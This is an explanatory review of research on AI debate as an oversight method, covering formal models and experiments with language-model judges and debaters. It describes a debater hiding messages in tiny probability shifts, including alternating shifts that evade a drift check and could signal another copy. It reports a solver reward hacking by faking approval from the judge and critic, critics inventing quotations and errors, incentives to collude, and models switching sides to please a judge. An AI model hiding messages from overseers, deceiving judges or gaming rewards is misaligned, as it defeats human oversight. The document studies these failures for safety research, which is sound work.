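This guarantee assumes that Bob picks at random. To protect Alice, he could instead pick a part he knew was true. But picking at random doesn't require knowing which parts are false, so in the formal model ordinary software could replace Bob, and Alice would have nobody to collude with. Replacing him would be harder with real arguments, which rarely have an agreed rule for combining their parts. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi remove the opponent and study protocols in which one AI system proves its answer to the judge. Some of their results also require the conclusion to hold even if a small share of the human answers are wrong.

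Li and colleagues also treat the judge's answers as correct by definition. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of claim, the protocol will reach whatever conclusion follows from that mistake. Even if the judge wrongly rejects only 1% of true claims, an honest Alice has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 debates without a rejection, so developers would have to look at how often she fails instead of rejecting her after one failure. They would also need an exploration guarantee, because a proof that honesty wins doesn't show that training will find the honest strategy.

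### Winning while pursuing another aim

Even when the verdict is right, a debater may still be able to choose which evidence to win with. Holland and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice has to show that it is, which is true, but she also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. If cracked welds and rusty cables would each be enough to win, she can talk about the rust, which suggests neglect. Everything she says is true, so Bob can't refute it. Debaters in the disclosure models select evidence in order to win, whereas Alice would win with either piece and chooses the one that favors her account of the cause.

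Holland and colleagues represent this by giving Alice two objectives. She maximises her chance of winning plus *λ* times her success at the other aim, where *λ* is how much she cares about it. They consider only strategies that keep her chance of winning above a set level.

Even a single correct answer can convey extra information. Suppose a bridge has four faulty welds, three on one side and one on the other, and Alice has to name one of them. If she inspects welds at random and names the first faulty one she finds, it will be on the worse side 75% of the time. If she already knows which side is worse, she can raise that chance by inspecting that side more often, and her answer will still be correct.

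Holland and colleagues' main model uses the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states a probability for each digit. Suppose she wants to reveal whether maintenance was neglected. She estimates every probability honestly, then adds a small amount, Δ, if it was neglected and subtracts Δ if it wasn't. If *K* is 1, the judge upholds an objection only when her figure is off by at least 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. They prove that shifts below 1/2,400 change her chance of winning by at most about 1.3 percentage points.

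Bob may well notice such a small shift, but the judge will almost certainly rule against him if he objects, so here opposed rewards encourage him to stay silent.

A reader learns almost nothing from one digit whose probability has shifted, but the information adds up over many digits. Suppose Δ is 0.0004, and each digit would otherwise be equally likely to be zero or one. A reader who knows this can count the ones and guess whether maintenance was neglected.

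| Number of digits | Chance that the guess is right |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53% |
| 100,000 | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 79% |
| 10,000,000 | 99% |

Doubling the shift lets Alice convey the same amount of information in a quarter of the digits, but the shift can't grow indefinitely. Bob makes his own estimate at every step and objects when it differs from Alice's by at least 1/300. If Alice's shift is that large, he will object about half the time, so he will almost certainly catch her within a few steps, and she will lose.

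This model supports a narrower conclusion than the bridge example suggests. It measures how much information the transcript contains, not whether the judge notices it. A person who checks a few steps won't notice a bias of 0.04 percentage points, but another AI system with the whole transcript might. Alice's hidden message is also true in the model. Holland and colleagues mention a way to measure how far a debater pushes the judge towards a chosen belief, but don't analyse it. They show that a correct verdict doesn't rule out hidden messages, but they don't show how much Alice could change a person's mind by talking about rust.

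### Checking for drift across rounds

Paying Alice for accurate probabilities won't stop her if she values her other aim more than the payment. Holland and colleagues instead let Bob make a second kind of objection: that Alice's probabilities have drifted in one direction over the last *W* steps, even if each is close enough to pass the ordinary check. The judge then samples all *W* steps again and adds up the differences. Random errors tend to cancel out while a constant shift accumulates, so the judge can detect a smaller shift with a longer window.

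If *K* is 1 and the shift is 0.0004, a window of 278 steps is enough to reduce Alice's chance of winning to at most 1 in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. Bob now has a reason to object. But Alice can lose this way even if her original claim was true, so developers shouldn't treat the verdict as an answer to the original question.

The new check gives the judge much more work. A window of 278 steps requires about 12 billion samples by the formula in the proof, compared with 20 million for a single step. The debaters' sampling at each step doesn't increase.

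Alice could also avoid the check by alternating the direction of her shifts. She could raise the odd-numbered probabilities and lower the even-numbered ones if maintenance was neglected, and do the reverse if it wasn't. The shifts would nearly cancel out over any long window, but a reader who knows the code would learn as much as before. This wouldn't help her influence a judge who doesn't know the code, though it could carry a message to another copy of her. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied, not to keep every hidden message out of the transcript.

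The check also doesn't apply to Alice's choice to talk about rust instead of welds, because the judge has no disputed probabilities to sample again. Bob could tell the judge about the welds, but this would confirm that the bridge is unsafe and help Alice win.

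## Experiments with AI judges and no training for debate

The image experiment in the 2018 paper is close to a feature debate. The debaters could show the judge only true facts, but they could choose facts that would mislead it. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of handwritten digits. Before any debate, they trained a small neural network, the judge, to name a digit from six of the picture's bright pixels, picked at random. It was right 59.4% of the time.

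Two debaters who could see the whole picture, one honest and one lying, then took turns revealing pixels until each had revealed three. Neither was trained to debate. Before every move, a search program of the kind used for Go tried 10,000 continuations and checked how the judge would react to them. This let the liar look directly for the judge's weaknesses and the honest debater look for ways to correct them.

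Irving and colleagues tried debate with and without commitment. Without it, the liar won if the judge named any wrong digit. With it, the liar had to name a wrong digit before the first move, and the judge compared only that digit with the true one.

| Pixels shown | Accuracy on random pixels | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
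| Six | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge had been trained on random pixels, so it didn't account for a liar choosing half of the pixels it saw in a debate. It still did better than it had with random pixels, because the honest debater's choices helped it more than the liar's choices hurt it.

Suppose the picture shows a 3 and the liar has committed to 7. The honest debater can reveal pixels from the lower curve, where a 7 has no ink. If the liar hasn't committed, it can respond by steering the judge towards 5, which has a similar lower curve, just as Alice changes 40-tonne lorries to 20-tonne ones when Bob objects. The honest debater then has to rule out all nine wrong digits with the same three pixels, whereas with commitment it can choose different pixels for each lie.

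The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and credited the liar with its best result, so the benefit of commitment didn't come from forcing the liar to guess which lie would work.

The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Most of the bright pixels in a 5 would also be bright in an 8. The difference is in the gaps, such as the one at the lower left of a 5. An honest debater could have proved that the digit wasn't an 8 by showing a dark pixel there, but the rules allowed only bright ones. Irving and colleagues think this is probably why the successful lies clustered on those digits. A hospital would have a similar problem if debaters could show it the tests a vendor had run but not that the weekend tests were missing.

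### When the judge can see the whole answer

The digit experiment gave the debaters information that the judge didn't have, as did Michael and colleagues' experiment, whose judges couldn't read the disputed story. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also compared debate with consultancy on mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, using weaker language models to judge stronger ones. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks than on questions about a passage that the judge couldn't read.

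*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, looks more closely at judges that can see both the problem and the proposed answer. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether it agrees. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model, the judge, decides whether the solution is correct.

The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Software can check the answers to both kinds of task, so the researchers knew when the judge was wrong. They compared debate with a milder form of consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution and never had to argue for an answer it thought was wrong.

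The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 60.8% accurate, but its macro-F1 is 0.378 because it never identifies a wrong solution.

| Task | Debaters (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain over consultancy, in points |
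|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, and the other two differences could easily be due to chance. The size of the gain depended on the instructions. With a simpler judge prompt, the larger Qwen pairing gained only 7.3 points, because the judge did better in consultancy.

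In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones at nearly the same rate. Hearing only from the proposer had made them more willing to agree with it, whether or not it was right. The drop in wrong approvals matters for training because approving a wrong solution reinforces the mistake, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

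*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) presented the same research to a wider audience. One reader worried that macro-F1 would favour debate, because it rewards judges for balancing their verdicts and judges in consultancy tend to approve too much. The researchers replied with ordinary accuracy figures, which still put debate ahead of consultancy by 10.8 points for the Gemini pairing, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for the larger Qwen models, so the choice of measure explained only part of the gains.

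The reader also objected that this didn't sound like adversarial debate. The researchers agreed, since the critic could endorse the solution and the debaters could both win or both lose. The experiment therefore tests whether a second opinion helps a weak judge, but not whether opposed rewards would make a debater give an honest opinion.

They had tried letting two models propose their own solutions, as in the 2018 game, but gave up early. If the judge scored each model only on its final answer, neither had a reason to engage with the other.

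For future training, Elasky and colleagues suggest rewarding one debater and penalising the other when they disagree. When they agree, both would be penalised if they were wrong and get nothing otherwise. If the judge decides what counts as wrong, two debaters who have agreed on a bad solution would both benefit from staying silent about its flaws, as they do under a penalty for confusing the judge.

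### Comparing debate with no debate

In June, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems for three of the pairings. Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight resulting combinations of task and models. But consultancy can make a judge worse, so a judge that reads only the solution is also a useful baseline for debate.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
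|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
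| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The gpt-oss models count as a success in mathematics because debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points, but the judge did just as well when it read only the solution. The consultant had misled the judge, and the critic only undid that harm. For the smallest Qwen judge, full debate in mathematics was five points worse than the solution alone. Debate clearly beat the solution alone in four of the eight combinations, all with the Gemini, Opus or larger Qwen models.

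In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) also found that debate was little or no better than a lone judge at spotting sabotaged research.

### Judges that stop checking

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims.

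A strong model may add little as a critic if the judge is already about as good at checking solutions. Models are usually better at checking solutions than at finding them, and in this study, debaters that solved 60% to 74% of problems could correctly assess 76% to 91% of solutions. But the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at checking than the judge reading the solution alone, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better, so neither had much to add to the judge's own assessment.

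For the second condition, suppose Bob says that Alice's program crashes when it receives an empty list. One judge traces the code with an empty list to see what happens. Another notes that Alice says the program works and that Bob has found a specific case where it doesn't, and concludes that Bob's criticism is convincing. The second judge's verdict may be right, but only if Bob's claim is true.

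The researchers went through samples of verdicts, recording whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. Among correct verdicts in the three successful pairings, it had done so at least 78% of the time in every format. In the other two, it checked much less once there was a critic:

| Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
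| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

A judge given only a solution has to work out its own reasons for a verdict. A critique supplies a verdict and reasons that the judge can repeat, which may be why these judges stopped checking. Further argument seems to have restored some, but not all, of the checking.

Surprisingly, the judges' scores on these programming problems barely changed. They may have deferred to a critic whose judgement was about as good as their own. Elasky and colleagues also found elementary arithmetic mistakes in the judges' checking, so it wasn't very reliable. Carro, Mester and colleagues found in a 2026 comparison that people corrected their judgements through debate, but weaker AI models failed to.

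These two conditions are still a hypothesis. The study had only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it is unclear which condition matters more. It is also possible that the successful models were simply more capable. The checking rates for programming come from about 20 transcripts per type of verdict.

The June results also cast doubt on whether judges that appear to check solutions actually do. Elasky and colleagues found that, for the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identifies correctly) fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong. They concluded that the judge was "likely just rubber stamping", even though they had told it to verify the solution itself. Yet this was one of the successful judges, and it had appeared to check 98% of the time in programming debates.

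Harder problems probably explain part of the fall, because a critic is more likely to be wrong about them. The judge and critic also come from the same family of models and may make the same mistakes. But a judge can write out a calculation and still arrive at whatever answer the critic gave it. A better test would give the judge a correct solution with a false criticism, then a wrong solution with a true criticism, and see whether its verdicts depended on the solution or the critic.

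In this study, the critics erred mostly by approving wrong solutions, so judges who trusted them rarely rejected correct solutions over invented flaws. A critic trained with zero-sum rewards might invent flaws more often.

### Why one critique was enough

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time, because the critic's opening had already supplied the useful information, such as an input that made a program fail or an example grid that contradicted the proposed rule.

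This suggests we could use AI judges with less compute by giving them a solution and one critique of it. Putting more compute into consultancy doesn't seem to work as well. In the programming experiments, adding another independent consultant didn't close the gap with debate for the larger Qwen models, because it provided more advocacy but no independent check.

But a reply may matter more when the critic has a reason to attack correct solutions. The critics in this experiment could agree with a good solution, so the proposer had fewer invented objections to answer. The researchers also measured only the verdicts and didn't test whether the extra speeches would be useful for training.

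### Siding with the judge

Critics in the May study could choose whether to agree with a solution that was either right or wrong. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let models choose sides on questions without an agreed answer, such as whether a scientist should continue a project after realising that the military will probably use it for mass destruction.

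The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers asked each model every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any for which a model's answer changed, leaving 145 of the original 300.

Before each debate, the researchers described the judge to the model and asked which side it wanted to defend. They wrote each description to conflict with what the model believed. For instance, a model that had put doing one's duty ahead of revenge might be told that the judge was vindictive and approved of vigilantes. The models abandoned their earlier positions much more often than when they knew nothing about the judge. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no such personality and was instructed to be objective.

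Having an opponent didn't reliably make the models stick to their beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched sides more often in consultancy, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. This is a concern for the 2018 game, where debaters also choose their answers, because both may choose the same answer if they expect the judge to like it. However, the prompt told the models that their goal was to convince the judge, so the result shows how they tried to win. They might have chosen differently if asked for the truth.

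Models won more debates when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues interpret this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments, it rated those that contradicted the debater's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

Another explanation is that the judge shared many of the debaters' beliefs. When the researchers repeated a debate, the judge chose the same side of the question 84.5% of the time on average if the debaters spoke simultaneously, and 85.9% if they took turns. If the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also disapproved of vigilantes, a debater who opposed them would have an advantage even if its arguments were no better.

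Without right answers to compare against, the researchers couldn't measure the judge's accuracy. The study therefore can't show whether debate improved the judge's verdicts, or whether a model that changed sides to please the judge moved towards the truth or away from it. Even a model that argues for what it believes may be arguing for something false.

### The advantage of speaking second

When debaters take turns, the second speaker can answer what the first has said and gets the last word. Carro and colleagues tested whether this is an advantage, using 290 debates for each of six pairs of models. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of each pair's debates. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won far more often than chance could plausibly explain.

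Some of this advantage may come from how the models got their sides. The first speaker chose a side after reading the misleading description of the judge, and the second had to take the other. First speakers therefore often defended positions they didn't believe, while the judge may have preferred the position left for the second speaker. The researchers repeated each debate with the other model going first, but if that model chose the same side, the second speaker still got the one the judge may have preferred.

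The second player's advantage is easier to explain in the digit experiment, because if the first player has a winning strategy, the second can usually adopt it by ignoring the opponent's last move. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 81.5% of games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. With commitment, it won 90.4% when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first, so the difference fell from 14.1 points to 3.0. With four pixels, commitment reduced the difference from 17.4 points to 2.9. This fits Kovařík and Carey's suggestion that a large effect of speaking order is a warning sign, since the game without commitment depended more on order and was also less accurate.

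Having the debaters write simultaneously doesn't completely solve the problem, because the judge still has to read one speech before the other. Carro and colleagues had the judge read their simultaneous debates in both orders. Elasky and colleagues always put the critic's speech after the proposer's, so their judges may have trusted the critic partly because it spoke last.

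## Experiments that train models to win debates

A model trained to win debates tries many arguments during training, and those that persuade the judge become more likely, whether they are real objections or tricks. A critic that is only prompted has not been rewarded for winning.

### Early training on reading passages

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a design in which two copies of a model defended the two possible answers to a question. The researchers also trained the judge on questions whose answers they knew, so that it could learn which ways of arguing led it to accurate verdicts. The judge read the whole debate instead of a single disputed claim. Radhakrishnan, who wrote the update, expected this to make debate less brittle but some questions extremely resource-intensive to settle.

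In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% at the start of training to 67% by the end. On 433 test questions, the judge became more accurate as the model got better at winning.

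Consultants also learned to win more often, but they quoted less of the story as training went on, while debaters quoted more. Most of the quotations in the consultants' second speech repeated ones from the first. An AI judge in earlier work had believed consultants about 90% of the time, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, so the team trained a better calibrated judge. Even with the new judge, debate was the only method they tried in which a stronger debater made the judge significantly more accurate.

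Winning and informing the judge probably went together because the judge couldn't see the story, so each new quotation gave it new information. By contrast, a judge of a mathematics problem can already see the whole problem and solution. These experiments also assigned the debaters their answers, half of them wrong, so the results couldn't show whether debate training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

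### One model as solver and critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a solver-and-critic experiment in August 2026 that could show this. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the solver, Alice, and the critic, Bob. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students.

The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. It solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The debaters' model started slightly below that rate and soon passed it. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and Alice and Bob divided the reward according to the votes. Both debaters could reason privately for as long as they liked, but the judge and the opponent saw only their finished statements.

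The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training Alice. In one, the judge read her solution without hearing from Bob. In the other, software rewarded her for matching the true answer. Debate is meant to remove the need for true answers, and debate training never used them.

As in the 2018 game, only Alice's first statement matters after training. Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a lawyer who argues as strongly as he can regardless of the facts. They consider the debate to have worked if Alice's solutions get better, even if Bob lies. Most earlier experiments used a different standard, which was whether debate made the judge more accurate.

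### How to tell that a model is fooling the judge

A judge that accepts everything can still have high accuracy, so Kenton and colleagues measured hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which shows how closely the verdicts follow the truth. The MCC is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

Let *TP* be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *FN* the number of correct ones it rejects, *TN* the number of wrong ones it rejects and *FP* the number of wrong ones it accepts. Then

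MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

Suppose Alice writes 70 correct solutions and 30 wrong ones:

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 0.53 |
| Fooled by Alice | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.20 |
| Fooled by Bob | 14 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 0.21 |

Kenton and colleagues defined reward hacking as a fall in MCC during training. MCC falls whichever debater is fooling the judge. This definition could overstate the problem, because as Alice improves, her remaining mistakes may be harder to spot even if she isn't trying to hide them. The clearest evidence of hacking is that her reward rises while her accuracy falls.

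### What the critic added

When Alice trained without Bob, her accuracy peaked and then declined, while the judge kept giving her higher rewards. With Bob, her accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed there.

| What determined Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

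Training on the true answers beat training with the judge alone by 4.67 percentage points, before rounding. Debate beat the judge alone by 2.11 points, recovering about 45% of that gap.

This percentage is uncertain because it comes from only three training runs without Bob, four with him, and one with the true answers. If that last run had peaked a point lower, debate would have recovered 57% of the gap, and if it had peaked a point higher, 37%. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the peak without Bob. They warn that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

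The lack of a decline matters more than the two extra points. The researchers could find the peak only because they knew the correct answers. A developer training a model on open-ended research wouldn't have those answers, and might keep training long after the model had begun to get worse.

The transcripts suggest why Alice got worse without an opponent. She learned to add comments to her solutions in which she posed as the judge or Bob and approved of her own work. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and later in almost all of them. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

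In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever is on top. At lunchtime, it is known only that the secretary has typed letter 8. Alice had to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. She answered 128 because she assumed that the secretary would type letter 9 first. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might arrive later in the afternoon or might already have been typed. After her mistake, Alice made up approval from Bob and the judge and added "Easy win." The real judge accepted the solution.

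With a real Bob, Alice still took shortcuts but stopped impersonating people. In another problem, she worked out the lowest value that one condition allowed and assumed it was the minimum. Bob pointed out in a short paragraph that no real numbers could produce that value. The judge never found the true minimum, but it confirmed Bob's claim and ruled against Alice. This is how debate should work, since the judge only had to check one objection.

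Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did. He learned to point out steps she had skipped, and also to complain about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. He eventually behaved the same way whether the prompt told him to confirm correct solutions or to attack every solution, because the reward influenced his behavior more than the instruction did.

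To check whether the debaters had stopped improving, the researchers had each of them play slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Bob seemed to level off after about a quarter of training and Alice after about 40%. The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying described in the 2018 paper, but they compared versions only 5% of training apart, which could miss a slower cycle. The comparison also wouldn't reveal a strategy that no version had tried.

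### When critics win by writing more

In the first attempts at debate training, Bob's critiques grew longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge tended to side with whoever wrote more. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed.

If the critic always wins, the solver, Alice, gets no votes whatever she writes. Her correct solutions then earn no more than her wrong ones, so training no longer favours them.

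The researchers fixed this by limiting Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising him for going over. Accuracy was similar under all three limits. At 150 words he became more aggressive, used more bold text and sometimes dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy remained stable.

The limits also restrict honest criticism. A sign error takes one sentence to explain, but a subtle gap in a proof might take a page. Bob can study the gap privately for as long as he likes, but he has to describe it to a weaker judge in 150 words. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, but they think debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. They would prefer a better protocol or a stronger judge to such restrictions.

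Bob needs restricting partly because he speaks second and can tailor his objection to Alice's solution. Kenton and colleagues see some benefit in this, because it forces Alice to be very convincing. But speaking second also helps Bob when Alice is right.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes the more targeted remedy of rewarding critics for objections that the judge can test, such as an input that makes a program fail. This should work well for programming, where software could run the test, but it would be harder to apply to a critique of a research plan.

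### Whether the penalties change the game

Before any penalties, Alice's and Bob's rewards add up to one. If *a* and *b* are the amounts they lose for breaking the rules, the total becomes

(*r* − *a*) + (1 − *r* − *b*) = 1 − *a* − *b*.

The game is therefore constant-sum only while both debaters follow the rules. Exceeding the word limit reduces Bob's reward in proportion to the excess. Formatting mistakes carry a larger penalty. If a debater doesn't mark its private reasoning correctly, a reward of −1 replaces everything it earned. If the judge gave Alice 0.75 and Bob made this mistake, their rewards would add up to −0.25.

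The formatting penalty probably makes little difference, because a debater can easily avoid it without changing its argument. The word limit matters more. Suppose Bob's limit is 100 words, each extra word lowers his reward by 0.001, and he needs 180 words to explain a flaw. Explaining it lowers his reward by 0.08, so he will do it only if he expects it to raise his share of the votes by more than 8 percentage points. Alice therefore benefits from making mistakes that take many words to explain, even if neither debater intends to collude.

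When Alice can reply to Bob, both have word limits and can gain by cooperating. Suppose a debater loses 0.05 for going over the limit. If only one goes over, that debater gains 0.1 in votes. If both do, the votes stay even and each still loses 0.05, so both would do better by agreeing to stay within the limit.

| | Bob stays within the limit | Bob goes over |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stays within the limit | Alice 0.50, Bob 0.50 | Alice 0.40, Bob 0.55 |
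| Alice goes over | Alice 0.55, Bob 0.40 | Alice 0.45, Bob 0.45 |

Both debaters would rather keep their speeches within the length limit than both go over it, so they have a reason to make a deal, unlike in a true constant-sum game. In a single debate, each would still do better by breaking the deal. Over many debates, the threat of retaliation could hold it together, as it does for the two petrol stations. Keeping speeches short could mean leaving out objections that need more space, though it isn't harmful by itself. Software that cut off every speech at the limit would remove this shared interest, because neither debater could go over.

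These numbers are illustrative, and Kenton and colleagues don't report debaters making such a deal. Their remark that the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game applies to the judge's votes, but not necessarily to the penalties.

### A weaker judge and an extra reply

To see what happens when the judge can't solve the problems alone, the researchers turned off its private reasoning and made it answer in fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts became less reliable under every method, most quickly when Alice had no opponent. Adding Bob helped, and letting Alice reply to him helped more, making her nearly as accurate as she had become in a two-turn debate under the stronger judge.

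Letting Alice reply hadn't helped with the stronger judge, which could already see through many of Bob's objections. The weaker judge was easily swayed, and Bob learned to invent quotations from Alice's solution and to claim falsely that she had misread the question, often in capital letters. When Alice could reply, she also used bold text, capitals and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than when she couldn't reply.

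In the last section's debates, which involved no debate training, replies rarely changed the verdict. But Bob, unlike the critics in those debates, earns his reward by attacking every solution.

### Debaters with instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also told the debaters to deceive the judge. They instructed Alice to hide a subtle mistake that would lead to a wrong answer. Alice did so at first, but sometimes revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." Training eventually made Alice ignore the instruction and solve the problems. Alice's accuracy then peaked at about the same level as without the instruction.

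In some runs with the weaker judge, Bob's prompt told him to make the judge reach the wrong verdict, which meant defending Alice when she was wrong. This is close to ordering the debaters to collude, and early in training Bob overlooked obvious mistakes and conceded to bad mathematics. But defending Alice lowered his reward. By the end he was attacking her, often by inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge accepted his claims. The judge's verdicts were worse than in ordinary debates, but Alice became about as accurate as she did in those debates.

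This is encouraging evidence that opposed rewards can overcome an instruction to cooperate. However, the instruction was easy to unlearn because both debaters sometimes failed to cooperate, whereas a debater whose actual goal was to protect its opponent might never do so. Kenton and colleagues call their test relatively mild and leave it to future work to test models that have learned to be misaligned.

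### Knowing the answer without being able to persuade

Bob's reward levelled off early in training, which could mean that he had nothing more to learn about finding mistakes. To test this, the researchers trained him separately on solutions from a fixed model, using the true answers. He learned reasonably well when they rewarded him for saying whether each solution was correct, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict.

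The judge may have rarely changed its decision, or been too inconsistent for Bob to learn what worked. Either would be a problem for the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

The rules also made Bob's job harder. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, and a flawed argument can still lead to a correct answer. If Bob found a mistake in one of her steps, the judge might have to solve the whole problem to find out whether it made the answer wrong. Judging the reasoning as well as the answer would be closer to the original idea of debate, in which refuting a single step can settle the dispute.

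### Better solutions from worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment in which the critic did learn to fool the judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the problems came from MATH, an older and easier set of competition questions. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in one version and the same Qwen model as the debaters in another.

The Llama judge's verdicts became much less reliable after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate in harsh, emotional language. When it had two turns, it sometimes began by agreeing with the solver and then attacked the solution in its last speech, when the solver could no longer reply. The Qwen judge became less reliable in the same way, but more slowly.

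Surprisingly, the solver still became more accurate. With the Llama judge, its accuracy fell between that of a solver trained without a critic and that of one trained on the true answers. With the stronger judge, the methods produced similar results.

Training can favour correct solutions even when the judge rejects most of them. Suppose correct solutions win 90% of the votes and wrong ones win 40%, and these figures fall to 25% and 5% after the critic learns to exaggerate. A correct solution still earns 0.2 more than a wrong one on average, and training continues to favour correct solutions as long as they earn more.

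This may explain why accuracy rose in the Qwen experiment but collapsed in DeepMind's runs without word limits. The Qwen critic made the verdicts worse, but correct solutions may have kept their advantage, while DeepMind's critic won almost every debate. However, the Qwen results come from a single random seed, and the researchers had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the solver trained alone.

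They suggest two changes to the rules. The critic could receive a large penalty if the solver shows that an objection is spurious, or both sides could write their final statements at the same time. The penalty depends on someone recognising that the objection is spurious, and a judge that was misled by it may not.

### Selecting arguments instead of training

Training is expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment instead tried best-of-N selection, which means generating many arguments and keeping the ones that do best with the judge. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500. The main experiment covered 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs, all chosen because Sonnet solved them in at most 60% of its attempts.

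When the researchers selected the solutions that the judge liked best without hearing a critique, accuracy on the programming problems fell as the judge's approval rose, but accuracy on the puzzles rose by about 20 percentage points. Adding an ordinary critique reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and the proofs. Adding a reply further improved the results for programming and puzzles but worsened them for proofs.

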